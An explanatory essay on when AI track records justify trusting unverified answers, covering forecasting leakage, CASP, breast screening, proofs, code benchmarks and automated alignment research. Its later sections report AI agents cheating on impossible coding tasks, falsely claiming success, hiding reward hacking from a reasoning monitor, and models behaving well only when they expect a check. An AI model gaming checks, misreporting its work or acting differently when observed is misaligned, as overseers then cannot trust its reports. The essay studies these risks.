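Some test questions reveal their own answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, or the visitor wouldn't yet know how to grade the reply. Or suppose a 2021 question was whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, could be answered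 by this kind of reasoning, without forecasting. The problem is worse when researchers write the questions afterwards from news reports. One set included a question about whether police would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit, which nobody would ask unless it had happened.

Search engines also leak later information, even when the user restricts the dates. A search for the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, limited to pages from before the announcement, returned a page dated January 2024 that highlighted the prize. Sites often update pages without changing the date, and search engines don't always have the date a page first appeared. A search for "Wuhan" limited to the years before the pandemic gave prominence to the city's virology institute, because the ranking of these old pages reflected what people had come to care about since.

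The model may also have seen the answer in its training data. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date when that data is supposed to end, but they mean it as a rough guide for users. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and answered that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of the meeting. They accept that it could have guessed, since in October newspapers were already discussing a visit. They recommend using only questions that resolve after the model's release, or at least a few months after its stated cutoff.

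Even a vague memory distorts the score a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a pull from the honest forecast towards the truth:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is the share of the distance between the model's forecast without memory and the actual outcome that memory covers. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the error without memory, and since the Brier score squares the error, the score is multiplied by (1 − w)². Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give 40% to an event that did happen, for a score of 0.36. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, w is 0.5, the forecast rises to 70%, and the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

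Zhang and Stadie show that the usual check for leakage, which flags a model if it scores better on questions from before its training cutoff than on later ones, doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, because a model's training data is more informative about the months just after it ends than about later ones. Collecting more scores would not separate this advantage from memorisation. Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that could not have seen the answers. With these methods they found a sign of leakage at one cutoff, and no significant leakage in five models that the usual check would have flagged.

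A more thorough solution is to train a model only on old text. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a family of models with strict cutoffs, and they describe their results as a conservative lower bound on how much is predictable without hindsight. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from 1700 to 1913. They then measured the probability that various models assigned to short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Models trained only on historical text assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's probabilities stayed fairly flat. The team behind Talkie, a larger model trained on text from before 1931, saw a similar drop that was sharpest for events in the 1950s and 1960s, according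 to Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*.

Even models trained only on old text are hard to keep free of later information. Scanned books carry library stamps and modern catalogue notes, and developers often use modern models to teach an old-text model to hold a conversation. Luo and colleagues note that Talkie could correctly name the American president in 1936. So far, these models have been more useful for measuring leakage than for showing how well AI can forecast. They are much weaker than current systems, and their surprise at the Second World War does not show that they could give it a well-calibrated probability. There are also too few events to test them on. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), which examines how models read central-bank statements about the American economy, finds too few mixed outcomes within a year to tell whether a model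 remembers individual quarters.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have collected proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but have not yet published. Teams predict the shapes from the amino-acid sequences alone and can't look up the answers in the literature. Assessors who don't know which team made which prediction then compare them with the experimental results.

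The main score runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of the percentages of the chain predicted to within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right position. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a small atom.) In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and the organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

AlphaFold also states how confident it is in each part of a structure, on another scale from 0 to 100. When Jumper and colleagues described the system in *Nature* in 2021, they compared this figure with the accuracy measured on 10,795 protein chains that were not in its training data. The best-fitting line was

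accuracy = 0.997 × stated confidence − 1.17

so chains with a stated confidence of 90 had an average accuracy of about 89. That is remarkably good calibration on average, but the correlation was 0.76, which leaves room for large errors on individual proteins. Terwilliger and colleagues looked for such errors in a 2023 paper in *Nature Methods*, by comparing predictions directly with experimental data. Many matched very closely. But about a tenth of the parts that AlphaFold was most confident about had substantial errors, large enough to matter to someone designing a drug to fit the protein. AlphaFold 2 takes no account of other molecules that may be attached to a protein and alter its shape, so some high-confidence errors are to be expected.

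By the 2024 contest, the assessors considered predicting the fold of a single protein chain largely solved. Complexes of several molecules were much harder. More than 30% of these targets were very difficult, especially antibodies bound to the molecules they attack, and each team got only about a quarter of the difficult ones right. Most teams built on versions of AlphaFold. One team that mainly used other methods succeeded on over 60% of the antibody targets, which suggests that agreement among the other teams would have been poor evidence that their answers were right.

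CASP can only use proteins whose structures researchers have determined by experiment. Many proteins are hard to study this way because they are floppy or unstable, and researchers would most like to rely on predictions for these proteins.

### Breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial shows what happens after an AI-supported reading marks a mammogram as clear. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups (HealthDay, 2026). In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system rated each mammogram for risk and highlighted suspicious areas, then one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read the riskiest. The trial therefore tested radiologists working with AI rather than AI alone.

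The later check is a count of interval cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define these as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. The Australian medical college RACGP gives the main results:

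| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 81% | 74% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, a difference of only about 11 women (roughly 82 against 93). With counts this small, the true effect could be anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that reading with AI is not appreciably worse than the usual method, and its results support that conclusion better than the claim that AI prevents interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of an aggressive type, but these comparisons rest on even fewer women.

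The figures in the table imply that screening found between six and seven cancers per thousand women in the AI group and about five in the control group. Most of the rise from 74% to 81% therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, rather than from fewer appearing afterwards. If some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, finding them raised the percentage without benefiting the women who had them.

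The hospital also can't tell from an interval cancer alone exactly what went wrong. The radiologist and the AI system may both have missed a visible tumour, or the tumour may have started growing after the scan. Radiologists can sometimes tell which by rechecking the old scan. The random assignment should make new tumours about equally common in both groups, so comparing the two groups' rates is fairer than judging either rate on its own.

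The results came out in January 2026, more than three years after the last scans and nearly five after the first. A hospital that used them to choose an AI system would be relying on evidence about software from 2021 and 2022.

### Calculations, proofs and code

Technical answers are often much faster to check, but the check can be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from physicists, each typically taking a world expert about a day or less. Every problem had a definite numerical answer that was hard to guess, so a computer could compare a model's answer with the expert's. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3.

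Chandra and colleagues first gave the AI system a lower score because they had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then went back to the experts, who found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with the system's answer. If Chandra and colleagues had trusted the original answer key, they would have counted the experts' errors as the system's. As AI systems come to match the experts who grade them, more of the apparent errors in their records will probably be the experts' mistakes.

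Only the "wrong" answers got a second look, but that matters less here than it would for the scan, because two separate calculations that give the same long number are probably both right. The risk that both are wrong is greater if the calculations were not really separate, and Chandra and colleagues say that some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems. The sample is also small, so one error in 50 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%, even if the problems were representative of all such calculations. Without web access, the same system got 46 right, and two of its errors were claims that a solvable problem had no solution.

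Proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose take more work to check. For First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), mathematicians supplied ten problems that they had solved but not published. Five AI systems had one attempt at each, and about 30 expert referees spent a week in October grading the proofs without knowing which system had written them. One system, Anthropic's Siege, did not submit an answer to every problem. Its record therefore needs two figures, how many problems it answered and how many of those answers were right, because a system that answers only when it is likely to be right can be very reliable and still leave many problems unanswered. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reported that the best model in the previous round, in June, got "six or seven" of ten right. Perhaps the count is inexact because referees can disagree about how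 large a gap a proof may leave.

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day, the proof had been written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, according to OpenAI's October 2026 post *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. People still had to confirm that the statement in Lean matched the conjecture mathematicians meant, but that is far easier than checking the whole argument. Nobody needs a track record to trust this result, because it was verified within a day. The proof is also weak evidence of how reliable OpenAI's models are on other questions, unless we know how many problems they tried and failed to solve.

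Code is usually checked with automated tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives AI agents real problems from open-source projects and runs tests on the code they write. The research organisation METR (2026) examined whether the projects would have accepted the code. Four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, as The Decoder reports. The developers would have rejected roughly half of the contributions that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their judgements. At that rate, an agent that scores 60% on the benchmark would write code the projects would accept for about 30% of the problems.

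According to The Decoder, many of the rejections were for code that failed to fix the underlying problem, not for poor style. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better. METR also points out that the agents tested could not revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. But the result shows how much a record can overstate reliability when the check covers only part of what the user needs. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers write many of them to confirm one particular change, so they may fail a correct solution that works differently.

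### How the records compare

| Record | Delay before the truth was known | Who chose the cases | Quality of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Weeks to months | Contest organisers, mostly from existing markets, platforms and data series | Very good |
| Protein structure | Usually weeks to months in CASP | Organisers, from proteins that laboratories had managed to study | Good, though experiments have errors too |
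| Breast screening | Two years, plus time for analysis | Women who attended screening and joined the trial | Good for comparing groups, less so for a single scan |
| Physics calculations | None, since experts had the answers | Experts the researchers knew | Very good once the experts had corrected their solutions |
| Formal proofs | About a day | The developer, who decides which results to announce | Nearly perfect |
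| Code | Minutes for tests, much longer for human review | Benchmark designers, from past problems in open-source projects | Poor for tests alone, better with review |

Only the breast screening trial took its cases largely unselected. The others used questions chosen partly because an answer existed or soon would, which makes it harder to treat the checked cases as representative of the unchecked ones. Forecasting contests come closer to a representative sample than the rest of these, since nobody knows the answers when forecasters make their predictions, but their organisers still leave out questions that would take decades to settle or could never be settled.

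The fastest checks are the least useful for building trust in unverified answers. Experts already knew the answers to the physics problems, and a computer could confirm the proof, so an overseer with the same resources could check the next answer instead of taking it on trust. The hospital can't check its next answer that way, and its best evidence comes from women scanned at least three years ago.

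## Does accuracy on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones?

Even a long and accurate track record covers only questions that somebody managed to check. To rely on it for the rest, an overseer has to assume that the system is about as accurate where nobody could look as it was where somebody did. This assumption has a precise form. If we sort questions into kinds, the system's accuracy on the unchecked ones is

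Σ (share of unchecked questions that are of kind k) × (accuracy on unchecked questions of kind k)

Suppose an AI system gets 95% of routine tax law questions right but only 60% of unusual ones. Lawyers check some of its answers, 90% of which are to routine questions, so its accuracy on the checked answers is 91.5%. If only 30% of the unchecked questions are routine, its accuracy on them is 70.5%. An overseer who knows the proportion of routine questions in each group can correct for this difference with simple arithmetic.

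The correction requires some checked questions of every kind, and the system must be equally accurate on checked and unchecked questions of the same kind. Checking a large enough random sample meets both conditions. But when nobody can check a certain kind of question, the overseer has no accuracy figure for it and must extrapolate from other kinds.

Uncheckable questions may be harder than checkable ones, concern a different subject, or take weeks of work instead of a minute. The system's training may also have differed. Training rewarded correct answers where graders could tell right from wrong answers, but on other questions it could only reward answers that the graders approved of.

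### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers have studied differences in difficulty the most. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, use a formula from educational testing, the Rasch model. The chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the system's ability θ and the question's difficulty β:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. Here is what the formula implies for three systems with good records on easy questions:

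| Right on easy questions | Right on questions 3 units harder | Right on questions 5 units harder |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 11% |
| 99% | 83% | 40% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 87% |

Small differences in accuracy on easy questions become very large on hard ones, and they take many checks to measure. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 checks with no errors to show that a system gets at least 99.9% of easy questions right.

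Real systems are less orderly than the formula. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested three families of language models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but the researchers found no range of easy questions on which the models made no errors. The newer models were also more likely to give a plausible wrong answer where older ones avoided the question. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such questions. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a system that can solve hard problems must be reliable on easy ones.

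Other studies test whether training on easy questions improves answers to hard ones. This matters for unverified answers because developers can train directly for correctness only where someone can tell what is correct. Early results were encouraging. According to Kordi and colleagues, Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that training on easy data worked nearly as well for hard questions as training on hard data. The same year, Sun and colleagues found that models trained on easy examples did not always answer harder questions better, but that models trained to grade answers could apply that skill to harder questions.

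Kordi and colleagues then tested this in finer detail. They used the results of thousands of language models to estimate the difficulty of each question in six datasets, and sorted each dataset into ten levels. They trained seven small models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped less as the gap between the training and test levels grew, and over some large gaps the models did worse than before training.

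*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained on the hardest of five levels did well at every level, while training on the easiest level did not prepare models for the hardest. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports more success in moving from easier problems to harder ones. After training on 802 of the simpler problems in a set, models did better on the more complex ones with nearly every training method. But when the same procedures appeared in a different form, the models gained almost nothing and sometimes got worse. A person might overlook that change of form or think it trivial.

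These experiments measure what training adds to a model, which is not quite what an overseer wants to know, but they suggest that accuracy carries over across small gaps in difficulty and does so unreliably across large ones. To use this finding, the overseer would need to know how hard an unchecked question is for the system, and people are poor judges of this. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly had little correlation with difficulty for language models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in a set of mathematics problems. In some other datasets, questions with longer answers were slightly easier for the models. The researchers' own measure of difficulty doesn't help with unverified answers either, because it requires knowing which models got the question right.

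### Predicting success from the question

One way to predict whether a system will answer an uncheckable question correctly is to rate what the question demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales for these demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences and understanding of other people's minds. A language model rates each question on every scale, from 0 to 5 or above. A system with an ability of 2 on one scale will probably fail a question that demands 4 on that scale, even if its abilities exceed the question's other demands.

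The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and ran 15 language models on them. For each model, they trained a simple statistical predictor to estimate the chance of a right answer from a question's ratings and how easy it was to guess. They scored each predictor on how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 again meaning chance. The average score was 0.84 on kinds of task the predictors had seen before, 0.81 on new kinds of task, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of about one, two and four percentage points respectively. Someone who knew only a model's overall benchmark score would have to give every question the same chance and would score 0.5.

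This is probably the best evidence that an overseer can tell in advance which unverified answers deserve more trust, since nobody needs to know the answer to rate the question. But the predictions got worse as the questions became less familiar, most of all for models that reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute some of the decline to a shortage of very hard questions. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. Current systems would get more of these questions right, leaving fewer errors for a predictor to learn from. All the test questions had known answers, so the scores do not cover the uncheckable questions that interest the overseer most.

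Another approach is to look at the system's reasoning. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a model to read another model's reasoning and estimate how often it would repeat its answer if asked again. They made the training data by asking each question ten times, which works even when nobody knows the right answer. Their predictor did better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 given the same reasoning, but it needed up to 600 further training steps to adapt to a new dataset. A system may also repeat the same wrong answer every time, so consistency is useful mainly as a warning when it is low.

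### New conditions, subjects and kinds of work

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied whether an AI weather model could forecast storms stronger than any it was trained on. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, they removed every cyclone of Category 3 or above from the training data of the model, FourCastNet, then tested it on Category 5 storms, the strongest class. The model could not forecast them accurately and greatly underestimated their strength.

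The researchers also trained versions without strong cyclones from only one ocean region. These could forecast the strongest storms there with some skill, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. So skill carried over between oceans but not from weak storms to strong ones. Someone who judged the first model by its record on ordinary storms would not have known this, and relying on it would have been most dangerous when a record-breaking storm approached.

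Carry-over between subjects is harder to study. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* discusses whether people who are right about one controversial question tend to be right about unrelated ones. For example, archaeologists long doubted that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture, with few exceptions, but later finds made this likely. If some economists held this view while it was unpopular, does that make their economic theories more credible?

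Even if accuracy on checkable questions correlates with accuracy on uncheckable ones, the correlation could easily mislead. Someone who always repeats the expert consensus will be right about most settled questions, but will be no help where the experts disagree. The correlation might also come mainly from people who are wrong about everything, and then it would not help anyone choose between two sensible advisers. In the survey data that Slate Star Codex analysed, people with better calibration held somewhat different opinions on unrelated subjects, but the correlations were 0.13 or less. Superforecasters are stronger evidence of a general skill, though the tournament that identified them asked only about world affairs.

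The consensus problem is worse for AI systems, which have read far more expert opinion than any person. A system could answer thousands of settled questions correctly by repeating what experts have written, yet have no special ability to settle an open one. A better test would use questions where the consensus later turned out to be wrong, but there are far fewer of those.

Ordinary work also differs from the short questions in most benchmarks. Suppose two models tie on an index that combines many benchmarks, but one is better at mathematics and the other at picking out what matters in a pile of documents. An employer who needs reports written should prefer the second, but could not tell this from the index.

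The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work. It gives AI systems real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether the results are at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A freelance project can fail for many more reasons than a physics calculation, including how it looks, so a good record on calculations is weak evidence that a system can draw up a building plan. Newer systems probably do better, given how quickly the best rate has risen.

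### Research that people judge badly

On other questions, human judgement is unreliable even when people can see the evidence. Much of the debate about these questions concerns alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Many AI companies plan to have AI systems do this research, and people may be unable to tell whether the results are right.

In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith classifies research by how people evaluate it. Research is easiest to evaluate when people can see whether a number has improved, such as a model's error in predicting text. They evaluate "normal science" through experiments and mathematical proof. They can evaluate "conceptual research", such as philosophy or speculation about the far future, only by thinking and arguing. Under this definition, Einstein's work on relativity was not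 conceptual research, because other scientists could test its predictions.

Carlsmith also separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect doesn't seem able to invent such a story. The same alibi from a cleverer suspect would be weaker evidence. Similarly, a convincing argument from an AI system becomes weaker evidence as the system gets better at constructing arguments, so the overseer has to rely more on what is known about the system itself.

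Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic about automating this work. People have been good at judging normal science, so they should be able to tell when AI systems do it well. They could then use those systems to run huge numbers of experiments on how AI behaviour changes as tasks become harder to check. The results would help them decide how far to trust AI systems with conceptual research. For example, if people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train a system at level 1 and test it at level 2. How well it does there is some evidence of how it would do at level 3.

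The last step is the weakest. Experiments can measure how well skill carries over from level 1 to level 2, but the overseer still has to judge whether the move to level 3 is similar, and the move from physics to philosophy is much larger. Carlsmith suggests testing AI systems on narrower philosophical questions, because philosophers often agree on what makes an argument good even when they disagree about the conclusion. Such tests could show that a system's work is as good as that of leading philosophers, which is all Carlsmith aims for at this stage, but not that its conclusions are true.

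Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two AI safety researchers, raise a more basic objection. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, summarises it as "garbage in, garbage out". People want AI systems to do alignment research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so a system trained on their grading will learn to repeat their mistakes. Grading is usually easier than doing the work, but the advantage may be small. In 2021, for instance, many people followed a long debate about how suddenly AI would advance and could not tell who was right.

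Clymer replies that graders who don't know the answer can still reward good ways of looking for it, such as changing one's mind in response to evidence and identifying the important uncertainties. To limit bias, graders should use questions on which they have no strong opinions, like how student loan policies affect university enrolment, rather than questions like whether guns should be legal. Several systems, each trained slightly differently, would then research a hard question for the equivalent of many months and debate it. Clymer asks only that they reach better conclusions than people would reach without them.

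A track record on easy questions supports trust in answers to hard ones only if both the ability to find the truth and the habit of reporting it carry over. Clymer expects the ability to carry over eventually, and points out that a system without it would not yet be catastrophically dangerous. Whether the habit carries over is more doubtful, because graders who cannot tell whether a conclusion is right will reward reasoning that looks right to them. Suppose one system reports what it has found, and another says whatever its graders will find reasonable. If both would give the same answers to every graded question, then by Bayes' rule the grades are no evidence about which system the overseer has.

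Clymer concedes that AI systems could plausibly be extremely sycophantic by default, telling people what they want to hear. The essay's argument is limited to systems that mostly try to do their job and keep trying as the work gets harder. Some readers thought this limit assumed away the main problem. One commented that the errors critics fear are subtle and hard to tell from good work. Another doubted that developers could prevent a system from distinguishing original research from problems people already know how to grade. A system that can tell the difference may be honest on those problems but not on the research.

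Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that the plan could fail even if no system sabotages the research. They imagine AI systems and people estimating how likely it is that the next AI system secretly pursues its own aims. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would mean giving the system a chance to do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers have to use indirect evidence instead, such as tests of honesty, then judge how much each result means and combine the results into one estimate. People are bad at such judgements and often fail to notice their mistakes.

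Combining the results is difficult. Suppose ten studies all suggest that the next system is safe. Each was certain to suggest this if the system is safe, and had a 50% chance of suggesting it if the system is unsafe. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would clear an unsafe system is 1 in 1,024, and an overseer who began 50% confident that the system is safe would now be 99.9% confident.

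Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how AI systems work, and there is a 10% chance that it is false. If it is false, every study would have come out favourably whether or not the system was safe. The chance that all ten would clear an unsafe system rises to about 1 in 10, and the overseer should be only 91% confident that the system is safe. Each study may be otherwise sound, but ten more with the same assumption would hardly help.

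In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity forced them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues warn that with powerful AI, people might discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous system. They also reject the common argument for optimism that AI systems already do well at some tasks without clear right answers, such as writing. People can train systems to write well because they can usually tell good writing from bad, so this success is little evidence about tasks that people judge badly.

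They expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the rest. AI systems may also make mistakes that would not occur to a person. For example, a system might give a test a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Some bad behaviour also seems to increase as tasks get harder. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Newer models may behave better, but these figures come from an extreme case of the situation at issue, in which the system has no honest way to satisfy the person grading it.

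The comparison with human researchers is the weakest part of the argument. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons for it but don't measure it directly, and AI systems can also find errors that people miss, as they did in the physicists' own solutions. Much of the disagreement with Clymer is about this comparison. If AI systems' hidden errors are no worse than those of human experts, relying on AI has little downside and saves a lot of time. But if training has concentrated the errors where nobody checks, a good record on checkable work could even do harm, because people may check less as a result.

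### Testing whether accuracy carries over

Clymer, Carlsmith, and Bowkis and colleagues all suggest testing AI systems on research the systems have not seen. Clymer suggests withholding everything after 2020 from a system's training data and seeing whether it can make the main discoveries of the following years. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent results in string theory, then seeing whether physicists from other specialities can reproduce them with the system's help. This also tests the overseers, who could not have judged the work alone. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes using unpublished conceptual research, which the system is unlikely to have read.

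Training data can leak later discoveries just as it leaks the outcomes of past events. The choice of questions is also biased. A finding usually counts as a main discovery because people later agreed it was right, so the test leaves out questions nobody has settled. Testing on unpublished research avoids some of this bias, but a system that disagrees with the original researchers may have made a mistake or improved on their work.

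Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks the most thorough tests would use analogous fields. Testers would choose a field that people now understand well, keep its results out of the training data, and ask the system to develop it from an early, confused state. Bowkis and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement, using tasks that only experts can check. A non-expert oversees the system and decides what to believe, and then an expert reveals the truth. Both designs can show whether a method of supervision works when the supervisor knows less than the system, but neither can establish that the result would hold in a field with no experts at all.

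Another Redwood Research proposal addresses the problem of approval more directly. Developers would train several copies of a system in the same way, but with graders of different skill. First-year students might grade one copy, graduates another and professors a third. The professors would then check all three copies' answers to problems too hard for the students, and the developers would plot accuracy against grader skill.

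If the three copies do about equally well, the quality of the grading does not matter much, and there is more reason to trust the copy that learned from professors on problems too hard for professors. If the students' copy does much worse, and its errors are the ones students tend to miss, the professors' copy probably has similar faults that only a better grader could find. Developers could also vary the difficulty and length of the tasks and look for a trend. Redwood Research doubts the results would be so clear, and assumes other work has already ruled out systems that behave well only when they recognise a test. The trend could also change beyond the range of the data, as the weather model's accuracy did.

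The length of the work may be less of an obstacle. If a system will work on a project for five months, developers can first give it a one-month trial and then extrapolate by a factor of five. A system working at 50 times human speed would do about four years' worth of human work in that month, but Redwood Research expects that people might need many months or even years to check that much conceptual work.

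Forecasts are easier to check, because events show whether they were right. Forethought suggests using forecasts of one to twelve months to study how to make longer ones. Researchers would instruct AI systems to reason in different ways, confirm that they did, and see which ways produced the best forecasts. They would then use the most successful ones for questions that nobody can check in time. This could also test Clymer's proposal, by showing whether the reasoning that graders prefer leads to more accurate answers.

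Forethought wants people to be able to understand the lessons, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work. A 100,000-word set of instructions might improve forecasts for next spring, but people can't tell whether it will work for 2040 unless they know why it works. Researchers could also test the lessons on models trained on no data from the last 3 or 30 years, although it is still hard to keep more recent information from leaking into the training data.

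A forecaster's reasoning matters as well as their score. Suppose governments of a certain kind have a 5% chance of falling each year. One forecaster is always certain that they will survive. Another works out the annual risk and compounds it over the forecast period. On six-month forecasts, both have an average Brier score of about 0.025, and it would take a great many checks to tell them apart. But only 46% of these governments survive fifteen years. The second forecaster would give that probability, while the first would still be certain of survival and would be wrong 54% of the time.

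## Can a system earn a good record without deserving trust?

The forecaster who never expected a government to fall had a good record because six-month questions rarely exposed the mistake. Other records mislead because of how the system earned them. The developers may have trained the system to pass the same checks that make up its record, or picked it from many candidates because luck gave it the best record. The system may also behave well only when its input suggests it will be checked. More checks of the same kind soon expose a lucky system, but they may not reveal the other two problems.

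### Training against the check

A teacher who knows the exam questions can raise a class's marks without teaching the subject. Developers can do something similar by accident if they keep correcting a system until it passes a check. The correction may remove the whole fault or only the part that the check can detect.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems give subtly misleading answers, and a check catches 90 of those and clears all the honest systems. If the developers discard every system that fails, 910 remain, and 10 of them (1.1%) are misleading. If the developers instead retrain the 90 failures until they pass, the retraining might cure 60 of them but only teach the other 30 to pass. All 1,000 systems would then pass, but 40 of them (4%) would still be misleading. Repeating the check would clear those 40 again, but a different check that the developers had kept out of training might catch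 them.

Real systems have learned to pass in this way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read coding agents' reasoning and could detect when they cheated. After the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, agents under strong training pressure kept cheating, but their written reasoning concealed it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview calls this kind of risk "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

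Training a system to pass a check can also improve the behavior the check is meant to measure. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after several incidents and built tests from the failures. Improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in real use. OpenAI could conclude this because it had evidence from real use as well as the test results, and an overseer should ask for both.

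### The luckiest of many candidates

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate systems from different training runs and settings, and every one of them is wrong 2% of the time. The developer checks each on 300 cases and releases one that made no errors. A single candidate has only a 0.23% chance of a clean run, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 has one is

1 − (1 − 0.98^300)^1000 ≈ 90%

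A buyer who sees only the winner's record would conclude from the rule of three, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below 1%. In fact it is 2%, the same as that of every system the developer rejected. (This assumes that the candidates err independently. Systems from one developer often fail on the same cases, which leaves less room for luck.)

Anyone who knows how many candidates there were can correct for choosing the best one by requiring more clean checks, and the number required grows slowly with the number of candidates. Bounding a single system's error rate at p takes about 3/p clean checks, while bounding the winner's among k candidates takes about (3 + ln k)/p. For 1,000 candidates and a bound of 1%, that is 990 checks instead of 300. Dominus made a similar allowance when comparing ForecastBench's many entrants with the market price. A buyer who doesn't know the number of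 candidates can test the winner on 300 new cases, which a system that errs 2% of the time would almost certainly fail.

### Behaving well only when a check seems likely

Call a system selective if it gives good answers whenever it expects a check, and some bad ones when it does not. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is selective and a 90% chance that it is honest, and assumes that an honest system would pass every check. If a selective system passes each check with probability q, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the system is selective after n clean checks:

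(0.1 × q^n) / (0.1 × q^n + 0.9)

A selective system that always recognises a check has a q of 1. The formula then gives 10% however large n is, because both kinds of system were certain to produce the same record. If the system instead mistakes 5% of checks for unchecked cases and gives a bad answer in a tenth of those, it fails 0.5% of checks. Its q is then 0.995, and its chance of passing 1,000 checks in a row is under 1%. The table shows how much the result depends on these mistakes.

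| Checks that a selective system mistakes for unchecked cases | Chance that it passes all 1,000 checks | Chance that the system is selective after 1,000 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 9.1% |
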